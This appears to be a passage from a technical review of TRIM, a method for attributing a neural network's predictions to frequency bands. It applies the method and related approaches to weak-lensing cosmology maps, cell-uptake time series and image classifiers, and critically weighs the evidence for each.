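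The researchers first had to choose an attribution method, since seven methods produced very different maps for the same prediction. They rejected methods whose maps stayed similar when random numbers replaced the network's weights. For deep Taylor decomposition, the maps from before and after this replacement had a correlation of 0.88.

Only two methods, the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input, showed no detectable correlation. Another method narrowly failed, with a correlation of −0.01, detectable only because the maps have so many pixels.

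The researchers did not test CD. The methods that failed propagate scores backward from the output, whereas CD splits activations during the forward pass, so their failure doesn't show whether CD would fail too. For TRIM, the equivalent test is to compute the frequency curve for a network with random weights. This test would also show how much of the peak comes from the number and strength of the waves.

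With the two gradient methods, Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues measured how much of the total attribution, defined as the sum of the squared scores, fell in different regions:

| Region | Maps | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative convergence | Without noise | 86% | 83% |
| Negative convergence | With noise | 13% | 2% |
| Very high convergence (above three standard deviations) | With noise | 36% | 68% |

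Without noise, the network depended mostly on regions with less matter than average. Noise hid the faint structure there and shifted the attribution to the brightest regions, where clusters are. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also found that voids played a strong role, using a network designed to base its predictions on groups of pixels.

This fits poorly with the idea that TRIM's network relies mainly on clusters, because the MassiveNuS maps contain no observational noise and Singh and colleagues don't mention adding any. It doesn't directly contradict that idea, because negative regions also contain fine structure, so a network could use high frequencies within them. The two studies also measure different things, since a gradient describes the effect of a small change and CD estimates a contribution to the prediction. Scoring frequency bands separately in bright and dark regions could connect the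 two results.

Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues also blurred their maps, which left about 1.5% of the strength of waves at ℓ = 10,000 and a third at ℓ = 5,000. Their network still reduced the area of uncertainty for Ω_m and σ₈ by about 20% compared with the power spectrum and four other statistics combined. Good estimates of Ω_m therefore don't seem to require the waves at ℓ = 10,000, although a network may use them if they are present.

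Noise would probably move TRIM's peak to larger scales, because shape noise is equally strong at all frequencies while the lensing signal weakens towards high ℓ. The noise was already slightly stronger than the signal in the blurred maps, and it would have exceeded the signal by more in the finer waves that the blur removed.

### Retraining without some of the scales

Another way to find out which scales matter is to remove some of them and retrain the network. Golshan and Bayer (2024), in *Massive νs through the CNN lens*, did this with a ResNet-18 and MassiveNuS maps. Their network had a different task, which was to distinguish universes with massless neutrinos from universes where the neutrino masses add up to 0.1 electronvolts, with Ω_m fixed at 0.3. Accuracy rose as they included smaller scales. For source galaxies at redshift 2.5, it reached almost 100% with waves up to about ℓ = 5,000.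 This supports the view that small scales in these simulations are informative, whether or not they are realistic.

Golshan and Bayer also rescaled the maps so that both kinds of universe had the same average power spectrum. Accuracy then fell to between 50%, which is the same as guessing, and about 60%. The network therefore relied mostly on the power spectrum for neutrino mass, as Singh and colleagues suppose for Ω_m. The same test with Ω_m might turn out differently. In the study by Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues, when there was no noise, adding the network's output to the power spectrum reduced the area of uncertainty by 93%, which means their network used much more than the power spectrum.

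The three best networks in Golshan and Bayer's search often highlighted different parts of the same map. Singh and colleagues report frequency scores for only one network that predicts Ω_m, so it is unclear whether the scores for another equally accurate network would peak at the same frequency.

Aymerich, Kacprzak and Refregier (2025), in *Interpretability of deep-learning methods applied to large-scale structure surveys*, retrained a network on noisy maps from 57 simulated universes. The most informative structures were about 12 to 18 megaparsecs across, more than twenty times the size that corresponds to ℓ = 10,000 in the TRIM experiment. Removing smaller structures did not worsen the estimates, but keeping only structures larger than about 24 megaparsecs did.

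These maps had pixels of 4.7 arcminutes and the researchers had already smoothed them, so the network never had access to the scales where TRIM found its peak. Retraining also differs from TRIM because a new network can make up for missing information by using information that the original network ignored. A scale may therefore be unnecessary even though the original network used it.

The study also supports TRIM's design, in which the network keeps working on pixels. When Aymerich and colleagues gave the network the Fourier transform of the maps as input instead, it performed significantly worse, although the transform loses no information.

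Gas is another reason to avoid very small scales on real data. MassiveNuS treats all matter as particles that interact only through gravity, but real clusters also contain gas, which exploding stars and black holes push around. *Mitigating baryonic effects in weak lensing with higher-order statistics* (2026) calculates how much of the power spectrum a survey can use before such effects bias its results. For a survey of 14,000 square degrees, about a third of the sky, the limit is ℓ = 460, well below the centre of the TRIM group's lowest example band, at ℓ = 1,350.

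## TRIM among related attribution methods

TRIM is one of five related methods that Yu's group published between 2018 and 2021. Two of them extend the first, contextual decomposition (CD). ACD arranges CD scores in a hierarchy, and CDEP uses them to correct a network during training. The group has mainly used TRIM in the fifth method, adaptive wavelet distillation (AWD). Researchers outside the group have since developed other ways to score frequencies.

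### Groups, hierarchies and penalties

Yu's group designed contextual decomposition (CD) to score phrases. In a Yelp review, the phrase "used to be my favorite" is negative, although "favorite" is a positive word. Murdoch and colleagues found that other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative because the rest of the phrase influenced its score. CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. TRIM also has to score groups as a whole, because a frequency band can contain thousands of waves, and adding up their separate scores would leave out their interactions.

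An image has too many possible groups of features to score them all. Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) starts from the highest-scoring single features, tries adding neighbouring words or patches, and keeps the additions that raise the group's CD score most. Singh and colleagues used ACD to show that a network recognised a hockey puck partly by the player's skates.

The evidence that ACD's hierarchy helps people is mixed. Singh and colleagues asked eleven students to pick the more accurate of two networks, where the weaker one was a copy of the other with some weights randomised. For film reviews, students did significantly better with ACD than with Integrated Gradients or feature removal, but not significantly better than with plain CD. For handwritten digits, they did about equally well with each method. For photographs, they beat guessing only with ACD.

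The cosmology experiment used frequency bands of a fixed width. ACD could in principle merge neighbouring frequencies the way it merges neighbouring pixels, so that the network's behaviour would determine the bands.

Contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP) changes the network instead of describing it. The user specifies what the CD score β of certain features should be, for example zero, and training then minimises

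prediction error + λ · |β − target|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one test, each digit in the training images had its own colour, and the test images had inverted colours. An ordinary network learned the colours and classified only 0.2% of the test images correctly. The group then penalised the scores of single pixels, which contain colour but not shape, and accuracy rose to 31.0%. Penalising gradients instead gave 0.2% with one method and 10.0%, the same as guessing, with another.

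The TRIM paper cites CDEP as evidence that CD works. The test shows that lowering CD scores changed what the network relied on. However, the network's 31.0% accuracy is far below what networks achieve on ordinary digits, so colour still had a strong influence.

With TRIM scores, CDEP could also penalise a network's reliance on a frequency band. Cosmologists could use this to reduce reliance on scales that their simulations model inaccurately, although filtering out those scales before training would be simpler and more reliable.

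### How AWD learns a wavelet

Distillation transfers what a large model has learned to a simpler one. In adaptive wavelet distillation (AWD), the simpler model uses a wavelet transform. The transform represents its input with shifted and stretched copies of one short wave, so each feature has a size and a position.

Two short lists of weights, called filters, determine the shape. The low-pass filter h averages neighbouring values, and the high-pass filter g takes their differences. The transform then repeats both steps on the averages to reach larger sizes. The simplest filters are h = (1/√2, 1/√2) and g = (1/√2, −1/√2). They turn the two-pixel image (3, 1) into 2.83 and 1.41, which are its mean and half-difference, each multiplied by √2.

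Since g follows from h, AWD only has to learn one short filter. Ha and colleagues adjust it to minimise the sum of three losses:

- **Reconstruction loss:** the squared difference between the input and the version recovered from its wavelet coefficients. A small value means that the transform loses little information.
- **Wavelet loss:** penalties for breaking the mathematical conditions for a valid wavelet, such as the weights of g adding up to zero. It also includes λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which favours wavelets that describe the data with few large coefficients.
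- **Interpretation loss:** γ times the sum of the absolute TRIM scores, which favours wavelets that concentrate the network's attributions in a few coefficients.

The TRIM scores in the third loss come from gradient saliency, not CD. Each score is the rate at which the network's output changes with one wavelet coefficient. For the orthogonal wavelets that AWD aims for, these scores are the wavelet transform of the network's pixel gradients. AWD therefore favors a wavelet shape that compresses both the data, through the wavelet loss, and the network's sensitivity to the data, through the interpretation loss.

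This choice means AWD's results don't test the combination of TRIM and CD that the group used on the lensing network, because gradients and CD measure different things. Ha and colleagues leave other attribution methods to future work.

### Recovering a known wavelet

Ha and colleagues first tested AWD on artificial data. Each input was 64 independent random values. The outcome was twice the sum of three coefficients of a standard wavelet called Daubechies 5 (DB5), plus a little noise. A three-layer network learned to predict the outcome with an R² above 0.99. They then tested whether AWD could recover DB5 from the network, starting from a noisy copy of DB5 or from one of two other standard wavelets, Symlet 5 and Coiflet 2.

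The learned wavelet moved considerably closer to DB5, the true wavelet, from every starting point. It became almost indistinguishable from DB5 when it started from the noisy copy or Coiflet 2. The TRIM scores must have contributed, because independent random inputs look the same in every orthogonal wavelet transform, so compressing them does not help find the right shape.

However, the researchers chose λ and γ by measuring the distance to the true wavelet, which nobody can do with real data. The best settings also depended on the starting wavelet. Starting from Symlet 5 gave an accurate result only when λ was large, while starting from Coiflet 2 did so only when λ was small. The test therefore shows that good settings exist, but it doesn't show that a scientist could find them without knowing the true wavelet.

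It also shows why AWD needs to restrict its search to wavelets. In the true wavelet transform, the ideal gradient has three entries of 2, whose absolute values sum to 6. Spreading the same gradient evenly over 64 coefficients would raise the sum to about 28, but a coordinate system with one axis along the gradient would lower it to 3.5, with a single nonzero entry. AWD avoids choosing that system over the true one only because its features must be copies of one small shape.

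### Counting peaks in lensing maps

For cosmology, Ha and colleagues used a ResNet-18 that was trained on the same kind of lensing maps as in the TRIM experiment and had the same R². They distilled it into a wavelet, cut the resulting filters down to the 3 × 3 pixels that held most of their weight, and used them in an existing peak-counting method.

The method finds the local maxima in a map, applies the filters there to measure the shape of each peak, and makes a histogram of the results. It compares this histogram with the average histogram for each of the ten simulated universes, and predicts the parameters of the closest match. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error for Ω_m:

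| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Peak counting with the AWD wavelet | 0.0103 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.0116 |
| Peak counting with the Roberts cross filter | 0.0126 |
| Peak counting with the Laplace filter | 0.0137 |
| Peak counting with DB5 | 0.0157 |

The wavelet's advantage over the network is hard to interpret. Peak counting can output only ten known values of Ω_m, so its error is exactly zero whenever it outputs the right one, while the network can output any number and is almost never exactly right. Peak counting in this form could not give the correct answer for a universe with a new Ω_m. The network's error is also lower than the roughly 0.017 one would expect from its R².

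The comparison with DB5 is fairer, because both wavelets go through the same peak-counting steps. AWD started from DB5 and reduced the error by about a third. Ha and colleagues did not report a version without the interpretation loss for this task, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the network. The share of coefficients that matter for both the data and the network fell only slightly, from 0.620 to 0.610.

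The learned filters are symmetric and resemble the filters cosmologists already use to find peaks, which Ha and colleagues see as agreement with physics. But they chose λ and γ by how well the filters worked for counting peaks, which favours filters shaped like peaks.

In a separate analysis that is more informative about the network, Ha and colleagues scored the wavelet coefficients with TRIM and Integrated Gradients, kept the top 600 of 73,839, and converted those back into images. The images highlighted voids as well as bright peaks, which fits the pixel-based finding that networks trained on noiseless maps use both.

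### Predicting uptake by cells

The second application concerns how cells take in material. Part of the cell's outer membrane folds inward to form a pit, and the protein clathrin forms a coat around it. If the pit brings its contents into the cell, a second protein, auxilin, arrives and helps dismantle the coat. Ha and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the strength of the auxilin signal from the brightness of labelled clathrin at 40 time points. They used 2,936 examples for training and 1,005 for testing.

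They then used AWD to learn a wavelet from the LSTM. For each example, they took the six largest coefficients at each of five scales and fitted a linear model to these 30 numbers. Singh gives the results:

| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| Linear model with the AWD wavelet | 0.262 |
| LSTM | 0.237 |
| Linear model with AWD, without the interpretation loss | 0.231 |
| Linear model with DB5 | 0.197 |

This table separates the effect of TRIM from that of adapting the wavelet to the data. Adapting the wavelet without TRIM raised R² by 0.034 over DB5, and the interpretation loss added another 0.031. The linear model predicted better than the LSTM only with this loss, and it was more than 200 times faster.

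The differences are small, though, and every model leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. The AWD result varied by only about 0.001 across five training runs, but testing on 1,005 examples adds an uncertainty of roughly 0.02 to a single R² near 0.25. Comparisons between models on the same examples are more precise, but Ha and colleagues report no uncertainty for them.

The learned wavelet responds to a large build-up of clathrin followed by a sharp drop. This matches what biologists know about successful pits, whose coats grow and then quickly disassemble. The shape was similar in all five runs.

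### Better predictions and faithful attributions

These results support using the wavelet for prediction. They also make faithfulness less urgent for a biologist, who can read the linear model directly without an attribution method. Singh's thesis also develops other simple models, on the principle that fitting a simple model is preferable to inspecting a complex one.

The results are weaker evidence that the TRIM scores describe the LSTM, because Ha and colleagues compared the linear model's predictions with measured auxilin, not with the LSTM's predictions. A model that outperforms the LSTM must disagree with it on some examples, and they don't report how closely the two agree. Of the group's three criteria, they measured predictive accuracy but not descriptive accuracy.

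The interpretation loss could also help for reasons unrelated to what the LSTM learned. Extra penalties often improve predictions from small datasets by ruling out implausible solutions, and this one gave the researchers another setting, γ, to tune. Repeating the experiment with gradients from an untrained LSTM would test this. If R² again reached 0.262, the improvement could not be due to what the LSTM learned. If R² fell back to about 0.231, the trained LSTM's gradients must contain something useful that it learned, though they might still describe its predictions poorly.

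### Integrated Gradients in other feature spaces

Cross-Domain Integrated Gradients, published in 2025, starts with the same step as TRIM. *Time series saliency maps* introduced the method, which applies Integrated Gradients to f ∘ T⁻¹. The score of a real-valued transformed feature zᵢ is

(zᵢ − ẑᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂(f ∘ T⁻¹)/∂zᵢ dt

where ẑᵢ is the feature's value at the baseline and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. TRIM gives the same scores when its attribution method is Integrated Gradients, a combination that Yu's group had already used on city sounds in 2020.

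The 2025 method adds a way to score complex numbers. The Fourier transform represents each wave as a complex number, whose two parts together determine the wave's strength and the position of its crests. The method treats these parts as two real inputs and adds their scores to get the wave's score. The scores of all waves then sum to the difference between the model's predictions for the input and for the baseline, whereas CD scores are not guaranteed to do so.

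The two-pixel network from the explanation of TRIM, f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), shows what T⁻¹ contributes. For the image (3, 1) and a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the pixels 2.25 and −0.75. Applied to f ∘ T⁻¹, it gives 0 for the mean and 1.5 for the half-difference. Both pairs add up to the output, 1.5. Applying T to the pixel scores instead would give 0.75 for the mean and 1.5 for the half-difference, which would credit overall brightness even though the network ignores it.

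The researchers tested the method on a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the highest-scoring 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 9 for random frequencies and 10 for the highest-scoring 3% of time points. The gap between high-scoring and random frequencies is good evidence that the scores identify frequencies the estimate depends on. The comparison with time points is less informative, because a regular pulse consists of a few strong frequencies but is spread over many time points.

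In a test on spoken digits, the best transformation depended on the task. The cepstrum gave the most faithful scores for recognising the digit, while combinations of time and frequency gave the most faithful scores for recognising the speaker's gender. This supports Yu's group's decision to let the user choose the transformation. TRIM's guarantees require the transformation to be invertible and differentiable, so they don't cover approximate transformations such as topic models, for which TRIM adds back the residual.

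*Time series saliency maps* resembles TRIM, but the similarity is not evidence of influence. The paper does not cite TRIM, even in its May 2026 version. It builds on virtual inspection layers, which give the same scores for the Fourier transform, and on MIX, which applies Integrated Gradients to wavelets.

### Removing a frequency or a pixel

Zechen Liu's team at Wuhan University gives two arguments for using frequencies instead of pixels. The first is that no pixel value means "missing". The second, from *Fourier Feature Attribution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is that setting a pixel to zero adds a new signal, a pulse that cancels the pixel, whereas setting a frequency to zero only removes a signal.

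This distinction doesn't hold algebraically. An image is a sum of single-pixel pulses and also a sum of waves, and both operations subtract one term from a sum. Subtracting a wave is also the same as adding the opposite wave.

The team's argument about what zero means is stronger, but it has an exception. The lowest-frequency wave is constant across the image, so setting it to zero changes the overall brightness instead of removing a pattern.

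Unlike TRIM, the team's other method, Fast Fourier Correlation, alters the image in a few steps to reduce the network's error, then scores each frequency by how well the altered image preserves or strengthens it. Liu and colleagues found that a vision transformer, a common type of image network, needed 4% of the frequencies to keep its original prediction for 80% of photographs, while a ResNet-50 needed 15%.

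They also measured how much more the network's confidence fell when they removed high-scoring features than when they removed low-scoring ones. With a ResNet-18 on small photographs, their method scored 6.59 and the best pixel method scored 2.87. But ranking the frequencies by their power in the image, without using the network, scored 6.34. Most of the advantage over pixels therefore seems to come from photographs concentrating their power in a few frequencies, rather than from better knowledge of the network.

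Neither of the team's papers cites TRIM, but the power ranking would be a useful baseline for TRIM too. If the frequency bands with the most power in the lensing maps also had the highest TRIM scores, the scores would reveal little about the network that the power spectrum didn't already show.
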